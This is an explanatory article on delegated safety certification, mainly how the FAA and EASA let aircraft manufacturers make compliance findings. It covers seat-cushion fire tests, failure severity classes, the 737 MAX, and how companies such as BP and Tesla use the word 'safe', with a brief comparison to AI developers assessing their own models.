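# Delegated safety certification: how manufacturers certify their own systems, and what regulators, companies and AI developers mean by "safe"

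## Certification, delegation and why authorities rely on manufacturers

In delegated safety certification, a public authority lets the maker of a product, or a body that the maker pays, carry out part of the official safety assessment. The practice is long established and well documented in civil aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that approves aircraft designs, and its predecessors have relied on private individuals for examination and testing since the 1920s. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2004) that such people and companies performed more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification activities, including medical examinations of pilots as well as the approval of aircraft parts. Carmakers, makers of medical devices and offshore oil companies work under related arrangements, and AI developers publish safety assessments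 of their own models.

In certification, a rule states what a product must do. Evidence of compliance, such as drawings, calculations and test reports, is used to judge whether the product does it. A compliance finding is the formal decision that a design meets a specific rule, and a certificate is the document issued once the findings are complete. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2022), the agency's manual for approving aircraft designs, treats generating the data, substantiating compliance and finding compliance as separate activities. Delegation is possible because different people can do each of them.

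### A seat cushion, from drawing to approval

Airliner seats contain a lot of foam. In the 1980s the FAA ran full-scale and laboratory fire tests on it and then tightened the fire standard. The FAA's guidance circular *AC 25.853-1* (1986) gave airlines until 26 November 1987 to comply. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Appendix F to Part 25*. Part 25 is the US design standard for airliners.

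Suppose a manufacturer designs a new cushion. Its engineers draw the foam core, the fire-blocking layer, the cover and the seams. They then build at least three sets of specimens, each with a seat bottom and a seat back, using the same components and assembly methods that the factory will use. A technician weighs a set, mounts it on a steel stand and swings a kerosene burner into place four inches from the side of the bottom cushion. The flame, calibrated to about 1,900 °F (1,038 °C), burns against the cushion for two minutes. Seven minutes after the start, the technician puts out whatever is still burning and weighs what remains on the stand, counting anything that has dripped off as lost.

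To pass, the sets must lose no more than 10 per cent of their weight on average, and at least two-thirds of them must each stay within 10 per cent. The burn length must not exceed 17 inches on a cushion 18 inches wide, and in at least two-thirds of the sets the burn must not reach the far side. Three sets that lose 8, 9 and 12 per cent pass on weight because the average is 9.7 and two of the three are within the limit. Three that lose 6, 11 and 11 per cent have a lower average, 9.3, but fail because only one is within the limit. A cushion that complies can still burn, but under one kind of flame it burns within limits that the rule sets in advance.

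The manufacturer now has two kinds of document, which the FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings*, a guide for the people who sign, calls descriptive data and substantiating data. Descriptive data, such as the cushion's drawings, define the final design. Substantiating data, such as the burn report, give evidence of how or why the design meets the standard.

An engineer called a designated engineering representative often decides whether the report satisfies the rule. The FAA authorises these representatives to make findings on its behalf, and they may work for the manufacturer. The FAA's *Approval of Flammability Test Data in Support of Major Repairs* (2010) quotes their handbook, which requires an approved test plan and a test article that represents the final configuration in a certification project. The representative reviews the data and signs a one-page form that lists each drawing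 and report by number and revision and names the exact paragraphs of the regulation. Other engineers may help with the evaluation, but only the representative signs the form and takes responsibility for it. The form then goes to the FAA's project office. The form approves only the data and does not permit the manufacturer to produce the cushion.

Someone also has to confirm before the burn test that the specimens match the drawings. For repairs and alterations, the 2010 order allows the representative to accept the applicant's signed statement that they match, with no further FAA inspection. The company's statement can therefore become part of the record before anyone makes a finding.

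### The design and the individual aircraft

The finding on the cushion is one of thousands that support the aircraft's type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. Chief Justice Warren Burger (1984), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in a case about two aircraft fires, described the order in which certificates are issued. The manufacturer first obtains the type certificate. It then needs a production certificate, for which it must show that its quality-control system can produce duplicates that match the approved design. Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which attests that it conforms to that design and is in condition for safe operation. Nobody may lawfully fly an aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate.

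News reports that call an aircraft "certified" often don't specify whether they are referring to its type certificate or its airworthiness certificate. If a factory worker fits the wrong cushion foam to one aircraft, the type certificate remains valid, but that aircraft should not receive its airworthiness certificate. If the approved cushion design is faulty, every aircraft built to it has the fault, and an inspector who compares each one with the drawings will find nothing wrong.

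The two certificates also differ in how long they last and in who may issue them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that a type certificate typically stays valid indefinitely. Manufacturers can have it amended for a new version of the aircraft. The Boeing 737 received its first type certificate in December 1967, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the model that crashed in 2018 and 2019, through an amended certificate in March 2017. GAO reported that FAA policy in 2004 barred private designees from issuing or modifying type and production certificates, no matter how many of the underlying findings they made. Authorised company employees may, however, issue airworthiness certificates for the FAA once they have inspected the aircraft.

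A regulator can issue a type certificate without examining every part of an aircraft. In one of the cases before the Supreme Court, a fire broke out in 1973 in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 operated by the Brazilian airline Varig, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the victims' families argued that the towel bin could not contain a fire, as the regulations required, and that the government had been negligent in certifying the design in 1958. The records did not show that any government inspector or representative had examined the bin. The Court held that the law barred the suits because how closely to check a manufacturer is a policy choice for the agency. Burger wrote that the FAA's duty is "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it".

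### Who checks and who signs

Authorities rely on manufacturers largely because certification produces so much material to examine. Burger cited one manufacturer's estimate that, for a new wide-body airliner, it would submit about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes and 2,000 engineering reports, and run 80 major ground tests and 1,600 hours of flight tests. Governments decide who examines such material in four main ways.

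| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence | Who signs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority checks | The manufacturer, which submits data to the authority | The authority's own staff | FAA engineers reviewing a novel design feature |
| The manufacturer's staff check for the authority | The manufacturer; the authority can inspect it | An employee, in the authority's name | US designated engineering representatives |
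| An outside body paid by the manufacturer checks | The manufacturer, which opens its file to the body | The outside body, in its own name | European notified bodies for many medical devices |
| The manufacturer declares | The manufacturer; the authority may ask for it later | The manufacturer | US carmakers |

In every row, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence because it designs the product and runs the tests. An authority that checks directly is therefore mostly reviewing the manufacturer's own work. The government manual in force when the 707 was approved said that "complete detailed checking of data is not possible", so officials checked samples. They inspected a high share of an inexperienced manufacturer's parts, and a smaller share as they grew more confident in its inspectors.

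The FAA does not accept the term self-certification for what its designees do, and its grounds are legal. *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule behind the present US system, describes a designee as a "representative of the Administrator", the head of the agency. While performing a delegated function, the designee is legally distinct from the employer and must follow FAA policy, and the agency may withdraw the power at any time and for any reason. By contrast, a manufacturer that declares compliance in its own name acts only for itself. The difference is harder to see in daily work because the representatives, as Burger described them, are typically manufacturers' employees who know a design from helping to develop it.

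### US aviation delegation since the 1920s

Federal officials were using private individuals to examine, test and inspect aircraft by 1927 at the latest. In the 1940s the Civil Aeronautics Administration, a predecessor of the FAA, formalized the practice by granting authority to named individuals: engineering representatives for design data, manufacturing inspection representatives for the factory, and examiners for pilots.

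The agency first delegated authority to organisations in the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency. This first programme, the Delegation Option Authorization, covered makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the FAA and wrote the Administrator's power to delegate into statute. The FAA then added programmes piecemeal. In the 1960s it let repair stations with approved engineering staffs issue certificates for design changes. In 1978 it let airlines and repair stations use their own data for major repairs, and in the 1980s it allowed organisations to take on airworthiness certification. By May 2004 GAO counted 18 programmes, with about 13,400 individuals and 180 organisations.

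In 1998, an advisory committee with industry members proposed a single scheme for companies. The FAA adopted it in October 2005 as the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of a company's own employees performs certification functions for the agency. The ODA replaced four earlier company programmes and allowed the FAA to delegate any function that the statute permits. The FAA authorises the company, which now chooses the signatories by appointing the unit's members. The agency said it would review those choices until a company had shown that it could select qualified people.

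Of the 36 parties that commented on the proposal, 11 generally supported it and 14 opposed it. Opponents included United Airlines and unions representing aviation safety staff and air traffic controllers, and several objectors wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. By contrast, Boeing, Piper and an industry association complained that any FAA review of individual unit members defeated the purpose of delegating to an organisation. Slightly more than 80 companies held an ODA by March 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). In the third edition of a joint certification guide, the FAA and industry look forward to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in applicants' compliance work.

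### Why authorities delegate, and the objection

The oldest reason authorities rely on manufacturers is that they have too few staff. Burger thought it obvious in 1984 that the FAA, with fewer than 400 engineers, could not complete the review alone. By 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing had about 40. The shortage is partly the result of funding decisions. In 2007 the FAA asked for authority to charge manufacturers for certification, as US regulators do for drugs and medical devices, but Congress had not granted it by 2019.

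A second reason authorities delegate is that manufacturers have more specialist knowledge, but this also makes it hard for authorities to judge the work they delegate. A 1980 National Academy of Sciences study, cited in GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), found the competence of FAA certification staff far behind that of the engineers they regulated. Thirteen years later, GAO reported that the FAA had still not given its staff the guidance, expert help and training to catch up. GAO also reported in that testimony that the FAA delegated up to 95 per cent of certification activities to manufacturers' designees.

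Delegates may also lack the knowledge to assess what they approve. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 crashed after an electrical fire, killing all 229 people on board. An FAA designee, a company authorised to approve alterations, had approved the installation of an entertainment system that Canadian investigators thought might have contributed to the fire. The investigators concluded that the FAA's programme had not ensured that the company employed people who knew enough about the aircraft to assess how the system drew its power.

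Manufacturers value delegation mainly for its speed. Boeing officials told GAO that designees shortened certification times and let the company use its own resources more flexibly. GAO also surveyed 62 experts, including designees, FAA inspectors and academics, who ranked timely approval as the programmes' second greatest strength, behind the extra resources they provide. Company signatories can also keep working during a federal government shutdown, when FAA staff may be unavailable. The FAA argues that delegating routine findings to designees lets its own engineers concentrate on new and complex designs.

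An obvious objection to delegation is that the person who signs is paid by the company that gains from the signature. A late or refused finding costs the employer money, and the employer sets the deadlines and decides on promotions. In 2005 the FAA answered by pointing to the legal separation between designee and employer, and said that in its experience organisations' approvals matched its own in quality. GAO's review a year earlier had found no systematic safety problems, but the FAA had evaluated only 6 of its 18 designee programmes in seven years, which makes its claim about quality hard to rely on.

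Congress pushed for more delegation for years, then partly reversed that policy. A 2018 law directed the FAA to make full use of its delegation powers. In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress repealed two of that law's streamlining provisions. It also made it unlawful to interfere with ODA unit members, who act for the FAA but are still company employees. The ban covers undue pressure, which is when an employer interferes with these employees' judgment. Since September 2022, FAA policy has also required ODA companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the result to the agency.

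## What "safe" means in law, in engineering and in company use

An engineer who signs for a seat cushion confirms that it meets a fire rule, not that the whole aircraft is safe. Legislators, engineers and companies mean different things when they call an aircraft safe.

### Minimum standards and unsafe conditions

Under the U.S. Code's *General requirements*, the FAA promotes safe flight by prescribing "minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. The Code requires the agency to issue a type certificate, which approves the design, once it finds that the aircraft meets those standards and that its design, manufacture and performance are proper. Congress did not make "safe" itself the test for approval. Airlines have a stricter duty to provide the public with the "highest possible degree of safety", and the FAA must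 take that duty into account when it writes its standards.

The phrase "minimum standards" dates back at least to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, and US courts have had to decide how much meeting a minimum protects a manufacturer. In 2016 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let claims over the fatal crash of a small Cessna proceed under a state standard of care. A manufacturer with a type certificate may therefore still have to defend the design before a jury.

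Once an aircraft is in service, the regulator applies a different test. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the agency issues a directive, a legally enforceable order to inspect, repair or change an aircraft, when it finds that an "unsafe condition" exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC 21.A.3B(b) Unsafe condition*, a condition is unsafe if there is factual evidence, from service, analysis or tests, that an event may occur that would kill people, seriously injure an occupant, greatly reduce safety margins or overload the crew, unless someone shows that the event is as rare as the design standard demands. An unacceptable risk to people outside the aircraft also counts, as does a failure of features meant to protect people in a survivable crash. Cabin material that no longer meets the flammability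 rules is one such failure, so a faulty batch of seat cushions could be an unsafe condition even if it made no crash more likely.

The tests for approval and for safety in service can give different results. The CAA generally treats a breach of the design standard as unsafe, but allows the manufacturer to show that a particular breach is harmless. It also warns that an aircraft that meets every requirement may still be unsafe. The CAA's *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition* explains that a demonstration of compliance rests on predictions about how often components fail, how well crews apply procedures and how carefully airlines maintain the aircraft. Service experience may prove any of these wrong. The regulator then orders changes to restore what the CAA's *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives* calls "an acceptable level of safety".

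### Freedom from intolerable risk

The engineering definition also depends on what is acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which two international standards bodies publish for people who write safety standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. An engineer who calls a machine safe in this sense concedes that it may hurt someone. The guide advises against using "safe" or "safety" as a description, since readers may take it as a guarantee, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

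Similarly, in the definitions attached to *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes a risk assessment as an evaluation of whether a risk is "acceptable or tolerable". An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, but deciding what rate is acceptable involves a judgment about other people's lives that engineering alone does not settle.

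Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this division of labour to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that representatives of the public decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over both roles, measuring the risk of their own systems and choosing the threshold. They also object that AI developers often use "safety" to mean how well a model follows human intentions, whereas in systems engineering it means that a system does not affect its surroundings in a hazardous way.

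### Severity classes and their limits

The FAA sets numerical limits on the tolerable risk from an airliner's systems. The rule is section 25.1309 of the US design standard, and the current guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, works out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and assigns that effect to a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be. If a failure has no effect on safety, there is no limit on how often it may occur.

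The last column of the table applies these limits to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Each flies 3,000 hours a year, so the fleet flies 3 million.

| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Upper limit per flight hour | Events a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
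| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 0.3 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 |

A rate of 0.003 events a year means one event in about 333 years. If the fleet flew for 30 years, the expected number would be 0.09, or roughly a 9 per cent chance of at least one. That fits reasonably well with the FAA's verbal definition, which says that nobody should expect to see a catastrophic failure during the whole life of all the aircraft of a type.

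Each limit applies to a single failure condition, but an airliner has many. If a design had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet would average 0.3 such events a year, or nine in 30 years. The number 100 dates from the 1960s, when British officials were setting the standard for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed one per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together. Checking the total for every design was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the figures because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. It warns that the figures are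 not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

The limits are also approximate. Component failure-rate data are rarely precise, so the FAA asks only that a result be "on the order of" the limit. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, it may accept a calculated rate three times the limit. However, a calculated rate below one in a billion is not conclusive if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

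Fleet totals also depend on fleet size. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours will occur 30 times a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft and less than once a year in a fleet of 20, although a passenger's risk per hour is the same in both. Under the FAA's order on in-service faults, *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), engineers with enough data calculate both the risk to the whole fleet and the risk per flight or flight hour.

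A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The designer must assume that any one part will fail on any flight and show that the aircraft survives. Failures that share a cause count as one, so two computers that take their data from the same sensor do not protect against a fault in that sensor. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not occur, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to justify it.

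### What a change of class requires

Suppose an automatic system moves a control surface in response to one sensor, and the sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the manufacturer classifies the effect as major, that rate is within the limit and the design is acceptable. There would be about 30 false readings a year across the fleet. If the system is also similar to equipment already in use, the manufacturer can usually show compliance by reviewing the design and installation and citing a satisfactory service history.

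In the hazardous class, the same sensor fails 100 times too often. The manufacturer needs a detailed safety analysis and either a far more reliable sensor or a second sensor and a way to compare the two. In the catastrophic class, a single sensor is not allowed even if it fails only once in a trillion hours, because one failure would destroy the aircraft.

Adding a backup sensor can bring the failure rate within the limit of one in a billion hours, but only if the backup's failures are found quickly. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if the backup fails silently and nobody checks it for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the main sensor does can reach 1 in 100. The pair's failure rate is then as high as one in 10 million hours, or 100 times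 the limit. Someone would have to test the backup every 10 hours to bring the rate back to one in a billion. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in effect since September 2024, requires manufacturers of new designs to eliminate such hidden failures where practical, for instance with a monitor that alerts the crew. A change of class can therefore add a sensor, a comparison, a monitor, a warning to the pilots and the supporting analysis.

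The manufacturer makes the classification, usually early in the design, and the FAA acknowledges that it is a matter of judgment. Much of that judgment concerns pilots. The agency does not think it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If the crew can recognise the failure, and the response does not overload them or require exceptional skill or strength, the manufacturer may assume that they will respond correctly. It can then assign a less severe class to a failure that would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing. The FAA also asks manufacturers to consider what happens when the crew respond late or not at all, and to check their assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, in a simulator if necessary. Boeing relied on such an assumption when it assessed MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and classified a false activation in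 normal flight as major.

The class also determines how much scrutiny the system gets. A manufacturer that underestimates the effect of a failure will build less protection against it and do less of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

### Compliance and past record as company claims

Companies often use "safe" to mean that a product complies with the rules. In March 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing answered questions about MCAS by saying that the FAA had considered the system during certification and concluded that it met all certification and regulatory requirements. Outsiders can check such a claim because it rests on a numbered rule, a report and a signature. But the rule may be inadequate, and a manufacturer can then truthfully describe a dangerous product as fully compliant. When the FAA revised section 25.1309 in 2024, it acknowledged that its existing regulations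 did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophic accident.

Another common claim is that a product has a good record. In June 2016, after the first known death in a Tesla that was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, Tesla published a post titled *A Tragic Loss*. It compared one death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot with a US average of one in 94 million. One death is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one death in 23 million miles to one in 5 billion, so Autopilot could have been four times as deadly as the average or about one-fiftieth as deadly. Drivers also used Autopilot mainly on highways and in fairly new cars, whereas the US average covered every kind of vehicle and road.

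Records are more useful for common failures. If a major failure occurred at its maximum permitted rate, the imaginary fleet would have 30 a year, so a year or two of service would show whether the manufacturer's estimate was roughly right. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a catastrophic failure occurs no more than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without one, or 1,000 years at the fleet's 3 million hours a year. The rules for the rarest failures therefore depend heavily on analysis and backup systems.

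Concorde shows how quickly a clean record can change. It carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident until July 2000, when an Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Because the fleet was small and had made few flights, that one crash moved Concorde's fatal accident rate from among the best of any airliner to among the worst.

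### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

Industrial companies also report safety as the number of worker injuries for a given number of hours worked. Most injuries come from slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which happen often enough for managers to compare sites and see whether precautions are working. Process safety is the separate discipline of keeping flammable, explosive or toxic materials inside the equipment. Failures are rare, but a single one can kill many people. The best-known example of a company mistaking a low injury rate for good process safety is BP, which had an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005.

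After a maintenance shutdown, workers were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol components. One step was to fill a tower, about 170 feet tall, with liquid hydrocarbons. Operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none flowed out. The tower's level instrument was badly calibrated and could measure only the bottom few feet. It showed less than 8 feet when the liquid had risen to about 158, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

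The liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe and forced open the emergency relief valves, which sent it to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges. The drum's vent stack was open to the air and had no flare to burn off escaping hydrocarbons. When the drum filled, hydrocarbons shot from the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Those who died were contract workers who had no part in the restart. They were in or near temporary office trailers, some of which stood within 150 feet of the drum.

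The Chemical Safety Board's report (2007) counted eight serious incidents involving the same blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. Such warnings may not show up in an injury rate, because a vapour release that doesn't ignite may hurt nobody. The board concluded that managers who relied on the site's low injury rate did not have a true picture of process safety there.

Within five months of the explosion, the board urged BP to commission an independent review of its refineries. BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, and the panel reported in January 2007. It examined how BP managed process safety at all five of its US refineries and left the cause of the explosion to other investigators. The panel interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and had consultants review the sites.

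The panel accepted that BP had worked hard on personal safety and had substantially reduced injuries. But it criticized BP for treating the falling injury rate as evidence that process safety was also acceptable, which had created a "false sense of confidence". At all five refineries, not only Texas City, it found some tolerance of serious departures from safe operating practice and apparent complacency about serious process risks. It also cautioned that a period without a process accident does not show that all is well and may encourage complacency. One of its ten recommendations was that BP track process safety directly, using measures that would show weaknesses before an accident as well as counts of what had already gone wrong.

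The lesson did not spread far across the industry. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where an explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010. In a filing to shareholders the next year, the company described 2010 as its best year for safety performance, measured by the rate and potential severity of incidents.

### Safety as a corporate value

Before the explosion, BP had a stated goal of no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment. Many companies describe safety this way, as a value or a first priority. Regulators use a more demanding version of the idea. EASA defines safety culture as an enduring set of "values, norms, attitudes, and practices" concerned with minimising people's exposure to danger. Because the definition includes practices, an outsider can investigate a company's safety culture by asking whether employees report mistakes and whether a manager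 will stop production when they do.

A value matters most in situations that the rules do not cover, such as when a technician notices something odd and has to decide whether to mention it. It is weak as a public claim because it sets no threshold that a company could fail to meet. The Baker panel acknowledged BP's goal but found that the company's leaders had not made clear to managers and workers what it required of them in process safety. The survey and interviews also showed that the goal was a poor guide to conditions at any particular site. The panel found that the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State had the strongest process safety culture of the five refineries, while at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting, BP had not established trust and open communication between managers and the workforce.

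## How aviation authorities delegate findings to manufacturers

A manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before it can make findings about its own designs. In the United States, it must obtain an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) and then agree with the FAA on which findings its employees will make for each project. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead approves the company's whole design organisation and leaves every finding to it. GAO compared the two systems in a June 2022 report but could not judge whether either leads to safer aircraft. GAO based its description of the European system on what EASA and Airbus told it.

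### Application, manual and unit members

A manufacturer can apply for a type certificate without an ODA, but FAA staff then do more of the certification work and oversee engineers whom they appoint one by one. The agency controls who signs, but the manufacturer's schedule depends on FAA staff. An ODA gives the company more say over timing, and FAA officials told GAO that in practice manufacturers applying to certify airliners already have one. The Congressional Research Service counted only 13 manufacturers with authority to certify their own designs in March 2021. The FAA has its own reason to prefer ODAs. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from a trade association, quotes the agency's view that "managing organizations is more efficient" than managing many individuals.

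According to *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (Winkeler, de Andrade and de Oliveira, 2022), an ODA applicant must list the functions it wants to perform and show that it has the people, the facilities and long experience of FAA procedures. It must also explain where the proposed unit would sit in the company and how it would keep the rest of the company from interfering with the unit. If the FAA agrees, it issues a letter of designation and the company becomes the ODA holder. The unit must have at least two members.

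The application includes a draft procedures manual, which the FAA must approve. The manual sets out what the unit may do, the limits on its authority, the training and experience each position requires, and how the company will audit the unit. The FAA can set narrow limits to confine a company to work it has already done well, or broad ones so that it need not ask permission for each new task. The 2018 law that favoured delegation required broad limits unless safety and the public interest called for narrower ones. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that requirement, so the FAA no longer has to justify withholding work from a unit.

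The company then selects the unit members. It knows its own engineers better than the FAA does, but it could also pick people who are unlikely to object. Since January 2022, the 2020 Act has required the FAA to approve or reject each candidate within 30 days of the application. Candidates must be technically proficient and of good moral character, with no recent record of serious enforcement action. A company with approved safeguards may let a candidate start work while the FAA decides, but if the FAA rejects the candidate, it must review everything they did in the meantime. The FAA can check qualifications and records from an application much more easily than it can tell whether someone would stand up to a manager.

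Boeing had 1,399 unit members in 2020, with 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing, according to Winkeler and colleagues. Members may spend part of their time as ordinary design engineers, with the same managers and deadlines as their colleagues. When they act for the FAA, they report only to managers inside the unit. Boeing told GAO that working closely with designers helps members understand the systems they will later assess. FAA rules let members make findings on their own design work, though Boeing said its members do not.

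### The certification plan and the findings the FAA keeps

For each new aircraft, the manufacturer proposes a certification plan. The plan lists the rules that apply, known as the certification basis, and describes how the company will show compliance with each one, by calculation, laboratory test, ground test or flight test. For the seat cushion, it would cite the fire rule and the burner test. The plan also names the unit members who will make the findings, but the company may substitute a similarly qualified engineer without telling the FAA if its manual permits this.

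When existing rules do not fit a design, the designer and the regulator have to agree on other standards. The FAA records the negotiation in issue papers. In a law firm's briefing, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) describe setting the standards as the lengthy stage, because the designer and the agency go back and forth over volumes of data. Using an established rule is faster, and everyone knows in advance what passes, but a rule written for a particular design can address a hazard that nobody had in mind when the old one was drafted.

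The FAA then decides which findings to delegate. It is legally responsible for all of them and has wide discretion over the choice. FAA officials told GAO that they consider whether a system is new, how much a failure would affect the aircraft, whether the unit has the right expertise, and whether the FAA has staff free to oversee the work. When the FAA keeps a finding, it brings in an engineer who doesn't work for the manufacturer, but that engineer has less time for other work and may know less about a specialised system than the manufacturer's expert. The FAA can delegate even high-risk findings if it thinks the unit is better able to make them.

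The agency relies largely on the manufacturer's information to make this choice. The company's design engineers analyze the risks and sort the systems into higher and lower risk. FAA staff review brief descriptions of the lower-risk systems, ask for more detail on some, and may move a system into the higher-risk group. If a description leaves out the feature that makes a system dangerous, the reviewer may have no reason to ask for more detail.

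The 2020 Act bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical feature of an airliner until the agency has reviewed and validated the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond. Critical features include those whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The limit works only if someone has recognised the feature as critical, and that judgment starts with the severity class the manufacturer assigns.

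### The finding and the FAA's supervision

Once the tests and analyses are complete, a design engineer at the company presents the evidence that a system complies. A unit member, rather than the engineer, then compares the evidence with the rule, has any problems corrected and signs the finding. GAO reported that neither a second unit member nor the FAA reviews a delegated finding at this stage.

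Finally, the company assembles all the findings into a package for the FAA. Agency staff check that the package is complete, look at the high-risk areas and question unit members about test methods and data. They don't usually re-examine the technical basis of a finding to see whether an engineer outside the project would agree. A board of FAA staff confirms that all the findings in the plan have been made, but doesn't review them either. In February 2022, the FAA announced wider use of technical advisory boards, made up of specialists from outside the project. These boards look for design features whose failure could be catastrophic and ask whether project staff have reviewed the main issues.

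Supervision continues for as long as the company holds the ODA. The company audits its unit every year. At the time of GAO's report, the FAA also reviewed each ODA annually and audited it in depth every two years, comparing the unit's practice with the manual and examining a sample of members' work. The FAA could audit without notice but told GAO that it never had. It planned to replace the two-year cycle with intervals of one to four years, depending on risk, and to focus more on whether a company's system works and less on individual projects. There is a case for examining the system, because no agency could recheck the work of more than a thousand signatories, but a unit can follow every step in its manual and still approve a bad design.

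These audits cover only the delegated certification work, not the manufacturer's design department. FAA officials told GAO that they expect the department's engineers to disclose everything relevant about a system and any later changes to it. The manufacturer largely decides what its engineers disclose, and the FAA does not verify the disclosures.

### What "96 per cent" counts

Accounts of the 737 MAX often repeat that Boeing certified 96 per cent of its own work. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis*, a New York Times investigation from July 2019, reported the figure and attributed it to an FAA official. The figure described the situation by 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX. "Work" here could mean findings, documents or hours.

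GAO reported a better-defined figure. On airliner projects, the FAA has typically delegated 90 per cent or more of compliance determinations, the FAA's term for findings. GAO took this from a June 2020 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. Shares were this high before the ODA programme began; GAO's 1993 figure was up to 95 per cent.

The percentage of findings delegated counts every finding equally. Suppose a project has 1,000 findings and the FAA keeps 40, so the delegated share is 96 per cent. If the 40 cover the flight controls and the analysis of their failures, the FAA has examined some of the most dangerous parts of the aircraft. The share would still be 96 per cent if they covered cabin materials, or if the FAA had merely counted the other 960 instead of questioning the company closely about them. By this measure, Airbus makes 100 per cent of the findings on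 its aircraft, because the European system assigns them all to the manufacturer.

### The European design organisation approval

A European manufacturer needs a design organisation approval before it starts to design an airliner. EASA examines everything in the company that contributes to the design, including the qualifications of design engineers, which the FAA does not set. The company must run a design assurance system, a set of controls over how it designs aircraft and checks them against the rules. The system must include an independent check of the evidence.

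At Airbus, the design engineer who shows that a system complies signs the finding first. A compliance verification engineer then reviews its technical basis and either signs or rejects it. EASA forbids verification engineers from checking designs they worked on, and Airbus told GAO that its verification engineers advise designers but do no design work. Airbus then submits a declaration of compliance to EASA, which may accept it without further verification but can investigate any part of it.

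At the start of a project, the manufacturer divides the work into groups and assesses how likely non-compliance is in each and how it would affect safety. The manufacturer then proposes how closely EASA should be involved, and EASA decides. A conventional seat cushion, which the company has tested many times, might need little attention, while for a new kind of flight control, EASA might approve the test plan, witness the tests and read the reports. Before EASA issues the certificate, its engineers also review a sample of high-risk findings, including the technical reasoning.

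| | US authorization (ODA) | European approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | A unit that acts for the authority | The company's design and checking system |
| Who makes the findings | The FAA or its delegates | The company |
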